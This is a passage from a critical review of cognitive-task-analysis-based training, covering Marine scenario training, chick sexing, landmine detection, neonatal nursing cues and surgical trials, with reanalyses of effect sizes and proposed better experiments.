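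Klein and Borders then removed the discussion. They gave Marines four scenarios about civilians, including one where Marines had accidentally fired into a peaceful crowd and injured three children. The session took about three hours. The 29 Marines who saw the panel's answers matched its first choice at 46% of decision points in their first scenario and 59% in their last. The 31 who saw no answers matched it at 44% in their last scenario. The effect size is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.1.

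Klein and Borders describe the result as a 28% improvement, but the trained Marines gained only 13 percentage points. Each scenario had three or four decision points, so that is about half a decision per scenario. Eight of the 29 matched the panel less often at the end than at the beginning. According to the article, the researchers assigned Marines randomly at each of two camps, but all 29 who saw the answers were at the same camp. The two groups did start at similar levels.

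In another trial, 30 young Army officers used the same scenarios on tablets and took only 47 minutes on average. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%. The trial had no comparison group and everyone had the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may have been easier. Klein and Borders consider this unlikely, because the scenarios used first and last had produced similar scores among the Marines.

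Trainees can also learn to pick the panel's answers without learning to think like the experts on it. Klein and colleagues found that when they wrote scenarios to promote a particular attitude, the options tended to have "right" answers and trainees learned to game them. The researchers had also given the Marines a hint by telling them beforehand that the experts were good at gaining cooperation without provoking antagonism. To reduce the problem, they asked the Marines separately what they would do and what they thought the panel would do, and scored only the first answer. A trainee who wanted to look good could still give the panel's answer to both questions.

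Listing the options also gives trainees part of the answer. A Marine facing an angry crowd has no list of four things to consider, and thinking of the right one may be the hardest part. Klein and colleagues also learned to test the wording on trainees, who sometimes understood an option differently from its writers.

Above all, a trainee can match the panel and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues tell trainees that the panel's rankings are not "ground truth", but the trials have no other measure of success. In the Marine study the panel had three members, and where they disagreed, a trainee who chose the minority view scored nothing for it. If the researchers had kept the five experts they dropped and excluded the other three, the same training might well have moved the Marines towards intimidation, and their scores would still have risen.

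Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with the panel translates into performance on the job. They hoped to find out by studying nurses moving from university into hospitals. Two years later, Klein and colleagues reported that few clients had objective measures of performance, and that supervisors' ratings were the best substitute they had found. The method would be easier to test on fault-finding, because the designer of a PARI problem knows where the fault is. Researchers could count how often trainees and the panel each found it.

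## Teaching perceptual cues: chick sexing, landmines and sick newborns

Hatcheries have an objective measure of performance, which most ShadowBox clients lacked. If chick sexers disagree about a bird, they can cut it open and look at its sex organs. Egg producers want to remove males as early as possible to save on feed, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. In a day-old chick, the visible difference is in the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. A professional squeezes the vent open, looks for about half a second and sorts around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Yet expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002).

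### Chick sexing

The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 published photographs of chicks' vents without seeing what distinguished the sexes. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe watching and interviewing Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asking him to circle the critical area in each photograph. They then compared the circled areas themselves and noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, he agreed that this was the difference.

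Carlson therefore identified where to look, while most of the description came from the researchers. Some sexers did call males "round" and females "pointy", but none of the professionals interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check their decisions.

The researchers explained the cue on a single sheet, telling beginners to find the two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or slightly above. A male's bead would look round and full, like a ball or watermelon, and a female's would look either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Reading the sheet took about a minute. The beginners were 36 students and faculty members, about half of whom received the sheet between two tests on the 18 photographs.

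| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | Not retested |

The two groups of beginners came from different universities, so this was not a randomised trial, but they started at almost the same level. Instruction also changed which pictures the beginners got wrong. The correlation between their accuracy on each picture and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This fits the idea that the professionals rely largely on the same contrast, even though they described their work as matching "types".

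The beginners did not become better sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen pictures like them before. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed beginners' to 89.8%. The professionals were still well below their accuracy at work, probably because a sexer with a live chick can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. In one photograph, the camera angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called the female chick a male.

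The beginners also didn't have to hold a chick, open its vent without injuring it or decide in half a second. Even 89.8% accuracy would have been far too low for a hatchery. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. For every thousand chicks, a professional with 99.4% accuracy would have earned $7.84, and a beginner with 89.8% would have owed $26.72.

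The professionals estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95%. They took two to six years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best performance, and spent much of that time learning very rare types. The sheet seems to replace some of the early learning. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could shorten the rest, but they didn't test one.

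### Landmines

In *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value*, the psychologist James Staszewski cites the chick-sexing study as evidence that a model of an expert's skill can help other people acquire it faster. His own work was on landmine detection. In a 1991 US Army test of a new metal detector, the PSS-12, soldiers found nearly all the mines that contained a lot of metal, but only 3% of the dummies imitating the M14, a small plastic mine with hardly any metal.

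Staszewski (1999), in *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill*, identified two experienced operators who did far better with the same equipment. They were Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group, and his protégé. Minkel reports in *Swept Up in Land Mines* that Staszewski filmed them on a training ground and recorded the position of the detector head, its clicks and what the men said as they thought aloud. Army instructions recommended moving the head at three feet per second, but the experts moved it at about one foot per second, in overlapping sweeps. They used the clicks to build a mental picture of an object's outline.

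The cue was therefore a spatial pattern, and the operator had to move the detector correctly to produce it. *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training* (Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues, 2006) describes the version taught for the PSS-12's successor, a detector that combines metal detection with ground-penetrating radar.

1. Sweep the lane in straight lines, with the head level and no more than two inches above the ground. Each pass overlaps the last by a third of the head.
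2. When the metal detector sounds, trace the edge of the area in which it keeps sounding. Trainees mark the edge with poker chips at the three, six and nine o'clock positions.
3. Make short radar sweeps around the centre of that area, without crossing its edge.
4. If the radar responds repeatedly, declare a mine. If it stays silent, the object is probably clutter such as a nail, provided that the sweeps were done properly.

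For the original PSS-12 course, Staszewski and Alan Davison of the Army Research Laboratory buried hockey pucks fitted with small metal parts to imitate low-metal mines. Trainees practised each part of the task and received immediate feedback. Some of this came from a camera system that showed which ground they had missed. The training aids cost less than $7,000 in total.

*Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (Staszewski, 2002) summarises the trials. Twenty combat engineers who had just finished the Army's standard training were first tested on simulated mines. They found 91% of metal anti-tank mines, 74% of metal anti-personnel mines and 16% of M14s, and 57% of the targets overall. After 12 to 15 hours of the new training, one group found 94%. Staszewski adds that this was three times the comparison group's rate, which is hard to reconcile with the first test, in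 which the groups did not differ, unless the comparison group then got much worse. The rise from 57% to 94% is a safer guide to the effect.

Eight of the trained soldiers later searched for real mines with disabled firing mechanisms, on a gravel surface that made it harder to see which ground they had already covered. They found 97% of the mines, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90%. This is close to the performance of the experts, who found more than 90% of both high- and low-metal mines.

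Army instructors at Fort Polk, Louisiana, tried a much shorter version in September 2001 with engineers preparing for Kosovo. The soldiers first searched the lanes with the old technique. They then had a 20-to-30-minute class and a few minutes of practice each, and searched again.

| Target | Type | Old technique | New technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15 | Anti-tank, metal | 56 of 75 (75%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
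| M16 | Anti-personnel, metal | 54 of 75 (72%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
| VS-2.2 | Anti-tank, low metal | 66 of 225 (29%) | 159 of 186 (85%) |
| PMA-3 | Anti-personnel, low metal | 106 of 300 (35%) | 215 of 248 (87%) |
| M14 | Anti-personnel, minimal metal | 65 of 375 (17%) | 235 of 310 (76%) |

These totals fit 75 searches before the class and 62 after it, so some of the second searches are missing. Even if 13 more searches had found no M14s, the rate would have been 63%. More seriously, there was no comparison group, and soldiers searching the lanes a second time may have remembered where some targets were. Staszewski's summary also omits false-alarm rates, which matter because a soldier who declares a mine at every click will find more mines but take far longer to clear a road.

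In February 2002 the Army Engineer School approved the new course to replace the old one. Soldiers later used the successor detector in Afghanistan and Iraq. In tests in Afghanistan, operators who had not used the detector for a month or more found 73.6% of the targets. After refresher training, they found 98.6%. Supervisors who had not learned the technique could not see what the operators were doing wrong.

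The training itself may also have been a problem. Schweitzer and colleagues observed the 40-hour course for the new detector and concluded that soldiers who passed it were not adequately skilled. The soldiers had learned little about using the radar and were not confident in telling mines from clutter. The researchers recommended more hands-on practice, more time on the spatial patterns and more consistent feedback.

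### Sick newborns

Nurses in neonatal intensive care have to judge whether an infant is becoming ill before anyone knows the answer, whereas a mine-detection instructor knows where the targets are. Beth Crandall and colleagues asked experienced nurses, in critical decision interviews, about premature infants they had suspected of having an infection. From the interviews they compiled a list of signs, some of which were not in the medical literature of the time.

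A separate group of nurses approved the signs. The team planned to have both highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate the results, according to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Novices can tell researchers whether a description is clear enough to use. Crandall and colleagues also compared training methods, but their six participants were too few to establish whether teaching the signs helped.

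A related study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), gives more detail about what nurses knew that was not in textbooks. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it, and its early signs can look like those of an immature digestive system. The nurses described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then were asked for one in which they had suspected it wrongly and one in which they had missed it. Asking about errors partly corrects the bias towards successes in interviews about past incidents.

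Militello divided the accounts at the 117 points where a nurse's view of the situation changed. Two coders agreed well on which cues were present (kappa 0.81) but much less well on what the nurse did (0.50). A swelling abdomen was among the most frequently mentioned early signs. Nurses mentioned it at 29% of the points where they were least worried and at 44 to 45% of those where they were moderately worried. Many infants show such a sign at some stage without having the disease, so the nurses looked for combinations of signs.

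| What the nurse notices | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling abdomen, undigested milk in the stomach or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more signs |
| Two or more early digestive signs, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, or more pauses in breathing | Usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, who may stop the feeds |
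| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, no bowel sounds or visible blood in the stool | Calls a doctor immediately |

The nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but they often didn't separate early signs from late ones, and they included little about changes outside the abdomen. Much of what the interviews added was therefore the order in which the signs appear and what to do about each combination.

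An invented example shows why combinations matter. Suppose that 5% of the infants in a unit have the disease, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. Among infants with the sign, only 17% have the disease:

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.17

If a second sign is as common as the first and appears independently of it, 46% of the infants with both signs have the disease. In practice, signs often occur together for the same harmless reason, so a second one would usually add less than this. Militello's experienced nurses allowed for this by checking the infant's chart for another explanation.

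Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to assess infants differently from the five with one to three years in intensive care, but found few differences. The study could easily have missed some because the second group was so small. All five had at least two years of nursing experience, and Militello suggests that this may be long enough to learn the strategies. If so, the table might be most useful to nurses in their first months, but Militello did not use it to train anyone.

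Hospital records are a better check on the signs than nurses' approval. *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (Coggins, Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined how the signs that led staff to test infants for infection were related to actual infections. Such a study leaves out infants whom nobody thought to test, so it can't show how many infections began without a recognised sign.

### When telling people the cue is enough

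Biederman and Shiffrar think their sheet worked because the difference between a convex shape and a flat or concave one is easy to see from almost any angle. Once beginners knew where to look, they needed no practice to recognise it. The researchers give a similar rule for drawings of seven NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks: if the rear of the turret is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. People are much slower and less accurate when a judgment depends on a length or a degree of curvature.

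A change in an infant's colour is closer to this harder kind of sign. A trainee can read it on a list and still not know how pale is too pale. Rules that combine several features are also hard to apply quickly.

Practice on sorted examples can teach distinctions like these without anyone having to describe them. With practice, people get better at picking out the features that matter, which researchers call perceptual learning. The psychologists Philip Kellman and Mary Kaiser (1994) applied it to reading aircraft instruments. Trainees saw a set of instruments, chose what the aircraft was doing and immediately learned whether they were right. After one or two hours, people who were not pilots were as accurate as, and faster than, pilots who had about 1,000 hours of flying but had not done the exercise. As with the chick photographs, the test covered only one part of a pilot's job.

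How examples are labelled matters, as well as how many there are. In *The training and transfer of real-world perceptual expertise* (2005), people learned to classify ten kinds of owl and ten kinds of wading bird, either by species or just as "owl" or "wading bird". They saw the two families equally often. Learning the species names improved their ability to tell apart new pictures, and even species they hadn't studied, more than learning the family names did. A nurse may therefore learn more from photographs labelled "early infection" and "pale for another reason" than from the same photographs all labelled "ill".

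An expert who can't explain a judgment can still label examples for trainees, but it is better to label them by outcome when the outcome is known, so that trainees don't learn the expert's mistakes. For newborns, this might mean labelling photographs or videos with later laboratory results.

None of the three cases directly compares telling people a cue with giving them practice. The beginners at chick sexing who didn't get the sheet received no feedback either, so the study shows that a minute of instruction is better than trying again, but not whether it is better than an hour of sorting photographs with the answers supplied. Someone could run that experiment quite cheaply, with a third group that read the sheet and then practised.

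The mine-detection results suggest that such a combination would work best. At Fort Polk, the instructor in charge wrote that there was no time to teach pattern recognition in much detail. The soldiers there probably improved mostly because they learned to move the detector properly, which a sergeant can explain in half an hour. They found 94% of the metal mines but only 76% of the M14s. Staszewski suspects that cutting practice reduced detection of the lowest-metal mines in another short course, although heavy rain may also have affected the detectors. Soldiers, sites and targets differed between the trials, so the comparison is only suggestive.

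Concentrating on one cue can also make people miss others. While studying training for the newer detector, Schweitzer and Davison (*Tracker Mindset for Explosive Device Emplacement*, 2014) noticed that operators listened so intently that they overlooked disturbed ground and even the mine itself. The researchers then interviewed people who search natural surroundings by eye and wrote a course based mainly on how trackers find signs of an animal or a person. Practice examples could also help if some of the mines are visible but make no sound in the detector.

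## Does training built this way work better?

Neither the Fort Polk exercise nor the chick-sexing study was a randomised trial. Surgeons have run better-controlled trials of CTA-based courses, and one of them followed the trainees into their work with real patients.

### A trial on critically ill patients

Of the 12 studies that Edwards and colleagues reviewed, only a 2004 trial by George Velmahos and colleagues reported results directly related to patient care. In that trial, 26 new surgical interns learned to place a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein. The researchers randomly chose 12 to take a three-hour course that was designed on CTA principles and was mostly practice on models. The other 14 learned in the traditional way, from more senior residents. Within two and a half months, every intern placed a catheter in a critically ill patient while an assessor filled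 in a checklist. The interns also retook a knowledge test on which the two groups had started with similar scores.

The last column gives Hedges's g, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. A positive figure favours the course.

| Measure | Course | Traditional | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist (out of 14) | 12.6 | 7.5 | 2.77 |
| Knowledge test (out of 15) | 11.0 | 8.6 | 1.24 |
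| Attempts to find the vein | 3.3 | 6.4 | 0.87 |
| Minutes taken | 15.4 | 20.6 | 0.54 |

The difference in time could be due to chance. Two complications occurred in the traditional group and none in the course group, which Edwards and colleagues mention as a possible sign of better safety. But if two of the 26 interns would have had a complication regardless of their training, both would be in the traditional group by chance 28% of the time.

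The larger problem is that the researchers compared taking the course with taking no course. Three hours of practice on models would probably have helped the interns even if the designers had never interviewed a surgeon.

### An average of 20 studies

*Cognitive task analysis-based training* (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, 2013) combined 56 comparisons from 20 studies in surgery, the armed forces and other fields. The mean effect was 0.871, but the results varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.846. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee from a CTA-based course did better than about 81% of the comparison group.

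| Comparisons | Mean g |
|---|---|
| PARI (11 comparisons) | 1.598 |
| Critical decision method (4 comparisons) | 0.329 |
| CTA method not reported | 0.729 |
| Military settings | 1.439 |
| Non-military government settings | −0.171 |

This table is a poor basis for choosing a technique. PARI came from the Air Force, so the high figures for PARI and for military settings come partly from the same projects. Those projects also taught fault-finding, in some cases with computer tutors such as Sherlock that gave trainees a lot of practice. The figure for the critical decision method is very uncertain. If its four results varied as much as the whole set, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.2. The negative figure for government settings means trainees there did slightly worse with CTA-based training than without it.

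PARI also raises the overall mean considerably. The effect sizes from the 56 comparisons add up to 48.8 (56 × 0.871), and the 11 from PARI contribute 17.6 (11 × 1.598). The other 45 average 0.69 (31.2/45).

The 56 comparisons are also not independent. The catheter trial, for example, yields four effect sizes from the same 26 interns. If the more able interns happened to be assigned to the course group, all four would be too high. With 56 independent results, the confidence interval for the mean would be 0.65 to 1.09. If the extra comparisons within each study added no information, there would in effect be only 20 results, and the interval would widen to about 0.50 to 1.24, which still excludes zero.

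Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's mean also counts small and large studies alike. There are two simple ways to recalculate it. One is to average the results within each study, then average the 20 studies:

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₂₀) / 20 ≈ 0.99

The other is to weight each study's average by its number of participants, N:

(N₁g₁ + N₂g₂ + … + N₂₀g₂₀) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N₂₀) ≈ 0.69

The second figure matches the mean without PARI only by coincidence. The first figure is higher than 0.871 because studies that contributed many comparisons tended to find smaller effects. The second is lower because large studies also tended to find smaller effects. The largest study had 298 students and found an effect of about 0.27, which would put the average trainee ahead of only 61% of the comparison group.

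Weighting studies by their number of participants can greatly change the average effect. The four effects in the catheter trial average 1.36, and the effect in the 298-student study is 0.27. A simple average of the two studies is (1.36 + 0.27)/2 = 0.82, while weighting by participants gives (26 × 1.36 + 298 × 0.27)/324 = 0.36.

Weighting by participants is roughly the same as weighting by precision, since the variance of a moderate effect is about 4/N when the groups are the same size. But it assumes that the true effect is the same in every study, and the effect probably differs between a biology class and an Air Force workshop. A range of 0.7 to 1.0 therefore seems a fairer summary of these studies than 0.871.

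Even that range may be too high. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which could explain why the smaller studies here show larger effects. Another possible explanation is that small courses give each trainee more practice and attention.

### The surgical trials

Edwards and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They analysed knowledge and technical performance separately, averaged only randomised trials and gave more precise results more weight. The average effect on knowledge of a procedure was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) across four trials. The average effect on technical performance was 2.06 (1.17 to 2.96) across four trials with surgical trainees, one of which also included medical students.

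An effect of 2.06 would put the average CTA-trained surgeon ahead of 98% of those trained without it. Better content alone seems unlikely to produce so large an effect. Medical courses built on the psychologist Robert Gagné's nine steps for planning a lesson, which don't require CTA, have also beaten traditional teaching, with average effects of about 1.6 on knowledge tests and 1.8 on practical skills. Much of the advantage may therefore come from planning a course carefully, whatever the source of its content.

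The surgical averages also rest on very little data. The 12 studies had 327 participants in total, an average of 27 each. A trial of that size, split evenly into two groups, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations or larger. Any statistically significant difference found in such a trial is therefore likely to be larger than the true effect.

Edwards and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias in the studies they reviewed as "some concern". The researchers who ran those studies had not made their protocols available, so nobody can check whether they reported every outcome they planned to measure. Some also didn't test the trainees beforehand, and in groups of a dozen, chance can easily leave one group with more able people.

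The evidence also comes from few research teams. Maura Sullivan or Richard Clark, who wrote about the omissions of expert surgeons, co-wrote four of the 12 studies, including the catheter trial. The London surgeon Chinmay Gupte co-wrote another four. Two of the five reviewers had run one of the trials. This is common in a small field and doesn't make the results wrong, but large effects found by people with no stake in the method would be reassuring.

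### A trial with mixed results

Campbell and colleagues ran a fairer comparison than the catheter trial, because both groups took a course. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn emergency cricothyrotomy from a traditional course (14 people) or a CTA-based one (12). Each course had a slide lecture, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice with feedback. The traditional slides already described the procedure step by step, with pictures, and explained when not to use it. The CTA course had different slides, a script for the teacher, and a printed aid to consult during practice.

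Afterwards, the CTA group averaged 18.2 points on a written test of what to do and decide, and the traditional group averaged 16.7, a difference that could be due to chance. When they performed the procedure on a model, the CTA group scored 17.8 out of 19 and the traditional group 15.1, an effect size of 1.05. The five surgeons who marked the performance did not know who had taken which course. The CTA group was also more confident, and the widest gap was in recognising when *not* to perform the procedure (9.0 against 5.1 out of 10). The groups were about equally confident that they could find the right place to cut.

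These results fit the idea that CTA adds decisions more than hand movements. But the written test also covered decisions, and it showed no clear difference between the groups. The CTA group may also have done better on the model because the marking checklist came from the same expert interviews as their course, and they had practised with a printed aid based on that checklist. A trainee from the traditional course would lose a point for missing any step that the course hadn't taught, whether or not the step mattered to a patient.

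The two groups also had different teachers. The CTA group's teacher was one of the six surgeons interviewed for the CTA and had reviewed all the materials beforehand, while the other group's teacher had seen none of them. The researchers matched the two teachers for experience and teaching evaluations, but someone who helped create a course may teach it with more enthusiasm.

The article also has inconsistencies. Its table of confidence ratings lists 10 people in the CTA group and 21 in the other, although the trial had 12 and 14. The CTA group's average of 18.2 on the written test is higher than the 17 points available on the version taken before the course.

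### Better content or better presentation

If a CTA-based course works better, the reason could be its different content or the extra thought a designer has usually put into how to present it. Earlier trials had mixed up these two explanations, which Feldon and Stowe tried to separate in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*. They analysed the lessons from an experiment with university biology students, some of whom had CTA-based instruction. The wider project was testing whether students leave science degrees partly because nobody teaches them explicitly how to solve scientific problems.

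Feldon and Stowe found that the CTA-based lessons contained more specific information, and that this explained more of their advantage than whether the designer presented the material as a procedure or as concepts. This is some evidence that content matters. But specific instructions are usually longer, so the students may have benefited from more content rather than from anything that only an expert interview could supply. The researchers also compared existing lessons rather than changing one feature at a time.

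In newer trials, the medium often differs as well. Anderson, deMeireles and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found six randomised trials, all of which favoured the CTA-based training.

| Procedure | Trainees | Comparison group's materials | Result (CTA first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpal tunnel release | 100 medical students | Video lecture | 89% and 76% on a test |
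| Knee arthroscopy | 16 residents | Nothing extra | 19.5 and 10.6 on a rating scale |
| Nailing a thigh bone | 22 medical students | Manual | 77–82 and 58–67 points on four app modules |
| Tendon repair | 27 residents | Textbook chapter | 90% and 63% on a simulated repair |
| Hip replacement | 36 residents | Manual and video | 29 and 49 errors on a simulator |
| Partial knee replacement | 12 residents and fellows | Reference guide | Test scores up 22% and 10% |

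The CTA groups used interactive apps or websites that combined text, video and sound, while most comparison groups had something to read and one had nothing. An interactive version of the manual might have produced part of the same gain. The carpal tunnel trial made a more even comparison, since one group watched a video lecture three times and the other completed an app module three times, but only the app made students practise the steps.

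Edwards and colleagues suggest that the medium may not matter much, citing a trial that found no difference in results between a CTA-based study day and a CTA-based multimedia tool. However, a good multimedia tool could be as effective as a day with a teacher and still be much better than a manual. To rule out an effect of the medium, researchers would have to compare a manual and an app with the same content.

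Some of the gains are also smaller than reported. Ahmad, Bhattacharyya and Gupte (2020), in *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to train Orthopaedic Surgeons*, say that the CTA group in the hip replacement trial needed 92% fewer prompts and made 69% fewer errors in choosing instruments. According to Anderson and colleagues, the CTA group needed 13 prompts and made 29 errors, compared with 25 prompts and 49 errors in the comparison group, which is 48% fewer prompts and 41% fewer errors. The 92% and 69% figures match how many more prompts and errors the comparison group had than the CTA group.

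### Whether beginners need prior knowledge

Two trials in Edwards and colleagues' review found no benefit for technical performance, and both used only medical students. In one the students performed a cricothyrotomy, and in the other they removed a gallbladder by keyhole surgery. When Edwards and colleagues added the cricothyrotomy trial to the four with trainees, the average effect fell from 2.06 to 1.58. If the five trials counted about equally, the students' own effect must have been around 5 × 1.58 − 4 × 2.06 = −0.34. (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon had entered an effect of +1.16 for the same team's work, from a conference abstract.)

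Edwards and colleagues suggest that people need some surgical experience before they can use an expert's decisions. That is plausible for cues such as the resistance a surgeon feels.

But other medical students did benefit. Two of the six orthopaedic trials used only medical students, and both favoured CTA. Edwards and colleagues' review includes one of them, the trial on nailing a thigh bone. Those two trials tested knowledge, or had students swipe through the steps on a screen, so the students might still have struggled with real instruments. However, *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* describes a 2018 trial in which medical students used an app to learn to insert a chest tube, then did it on a pig model. They performed better and needed less help than a comparison group, though that group had practised a different procedure.

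Weaker course material might also explain why the two trials found no benefit, since neither explained how its material came from CTA. The gallbladder trial used Touch Surgery, a commercial app, and Edwards and colleagues found that studies of it gave no details of how its makers had consulted experts. But the carpal tunnel and chest tube trials used the same app and had good results. So it isn't clear whether the gallbladder students lacked experience, had a weaker module or were too few to show a benefit.

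The chick-sexing sheet worked for complete beginners, which also suggests that learners don't always need prior knowledge. What beginners need probably depends on the cue. Researchers could test how much experience matters in surgery by giving the same CTA-based course to enough students and residents to compare how much each group benefits. Campbell and colleagues included both groups in their trial, but 26 people were too few to divide further.

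### Recent trials and results at work

There seem to be few new trials. In *Cognitive task analysis (CTA) in orthopaedics*, Gill, Ahmad and colleagues argue that CTA should be an essential part of surgical training in 2025, and cite six publications as evidence since the 2020 review by Ahmad and colleagues. Three of them report trials that the review had already included, a fourth demonstrates the tool from one of those trials, and a fifth is a protocol for a study of automated telemedicine for cataract patients. The sixth reports a new trial, from 2021, in which novices who used a CTA-based tool scored 32 for a simulated repair of knee cartilage, compared with 24 for the comparison group.

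In a 2022 trial, *Serious gaming and virtual reality*, 40 medical students learned a keyhole hernia repair on the Touch Surgery app and on a virtual-reality trainer, in different orders. Those who used the app first needed 2.7 attempts on the trainer to become proficient at identifying the anatomy, compared with 3.2 for those who started on the trainer. The app made no clear difference to cutting and dissecting. The students who did slightly better had already spent time on the app, so this trial, too, compares more training with less.

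Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the trials are small and that few researchers have examined whether the gains carry over to operations. Results from a related kind of training suggest that the gains may be smaller there. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, reviewed courses in which trainees work towards a set standard of competence. Compared with other simulation training, these courses had a large effect on tests of skill but only small effects on trainees' behaviour at work and on patient outcomes.

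### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more from a trial with four courses than from another comparison between an app and a manual.

| Course | Content | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Experts' own explanation, without CTA | Recorded slides |
| Extended | The same explanation, expanded from textbooks to the length of the CTA course | Recorded slides |
| CTA | Content from CTA interviews | Recorded slides |
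| Interactive CTA | Content from CTA interviews | App |

Comparing the short and extended courses would show the benefit of more content. Comparing the extended course with the CTA course would show whether the interviews add anything beyond length, and comparing the two CTA courses would show the effect of the medium. A single narrator who doesn't know where each script came from could record all three sets of slides, so that keener teachers don't skew the results. All four groups would need the same amount of hands-on practice.

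*Video-based training of situation awareness enhances minimally invasive surgical performance*, a 2023 surgical trial, shows that this kind of control is practical. Both groups watched the same video clips, but for one group the clips stopped without warning and a question about the situation appeared. The researchers weren't testing CTA, but a CTA trial could hold the medium constant in the same way.

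The test also has to be fair to all the courses. People who haven't seen any of the courses could write the checklist, or researchers could measure something that doesn't require a checklist, such as the number of attempts to find a vein.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones, because the differences between well-matched courses are likely to be small. An 80% chance of detecting an effect g requires about 16/g² people per group, which is 100 for an effect of 0.4 and about 220 for the 0.27 found in the 298-student study. Even a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.4 would need 400 trainees, more than took part in all 12 surgical studies combined.

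## Does it shorten training?

Most of the surgical trials compared test scores, and a course can raise scores without being shorter. The claim that CTA speeds up training can mean that trainees score higher after the same amount of training time, reach the same score in less time, or do the job faster afterwards. In the catheter trial, the interns who took the course scored much higher and may have placed the catheter faster, but the course added three hours to their training.

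To turn a higher score into time saved, one has to know how quickly people were improving under the old training:

time saved = gain in score / rate of improvement under the old training

Suppose a new course adds 20 points. If trainees on the old course were gaining 10 points a week, the new one saves two weeks. If they were gaining only one point a week, the same 20 points count as 20 weeks saved. The most impressive claims about time saved therefore tend to concern skills that people had been learning very slowly.

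### Shorter courses

Researchers can avoid this conversion by shortening a course and testing the people who took it. In *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000) observed technicians finding faults in realistic settings in two studies. They combined the results with earlier research to develop a method called structured troubleshooting, and tried it in the training of Dutch naval radar technicians. The method combines a strategy that applies to any equipment with a description of the particular system by function, at several levels of detail. For example, a technician with a blank radar display might first work out whether the transmitter, the receiver or the display unit has failed before looking inside any of them.

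Technicians who learned the method solved twice as many faults as those with traditional training, and in less time. The method also took less time to teach, so this research supports all three claims. *Structured Troubleshooting* (2002) adds that the navy could cut the traditional training by 33%, for example from six weeks to four, without making technicians worse at finding faults.

The new training was also more practical and closer to the job, which may account for some of the improvement. An earlier project, *Training of systematic diagnosis*, suggests that the strategy alone would not have been enough. Novices in that project had trouble keeping track of where they were in a diagnosis and deciding what to do next, so the researchers built a computer system to guide them. The strategic guidance didn't help, possibly because the novices lacked basic troubleshooting skills.

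A smaller example comes from NDMA's collection of success stories. Caseworkers who decide on food assistance applications took a course built around a decision tree, with criteria for each decision drawn from a CTA. The course was six hours shorter than the ordinary version. Its trainees scored higher on the final assessment, and later audits found fewer errors in their work. But only 23 new employees took part, and practitioners had submitted the story to show the value of CTA. If the caseworkers kept the decision tree on their desks, it may also have prevented errors by reminding them what to do, whether or not they had learned more.

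### Spreadsheet tasks

People who write about CTA often cite a study of spreadsheet training as evidence of faster learning. Thomson, a company that sold online courses, compared two ways of teaching Excel, with 128 participants from businesses and colleges (Thomson, 2002). One group took the company's existing course, which taught one command at a time. A second group worked through five realistic tasks of increasing difficulty and looked up the commands they needed in the same lessons. This group had detailed guidance at first and none by the fifth task, in line with principles set out by the educational researcher David Merrill. A third group had no training.

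All three groups then did three new spreadsheet tasks.

| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tasks | 89% | 29 minutes |
| One command at a time | 68% | 49 minutes |
| No training | 34% | Most did not finish |

These results are evidence of higher scores and faster work. They don't show that the new course was shorter, because Thomson doesn't report the length of training separately for each group, only a single figure of about five eight-hour days.

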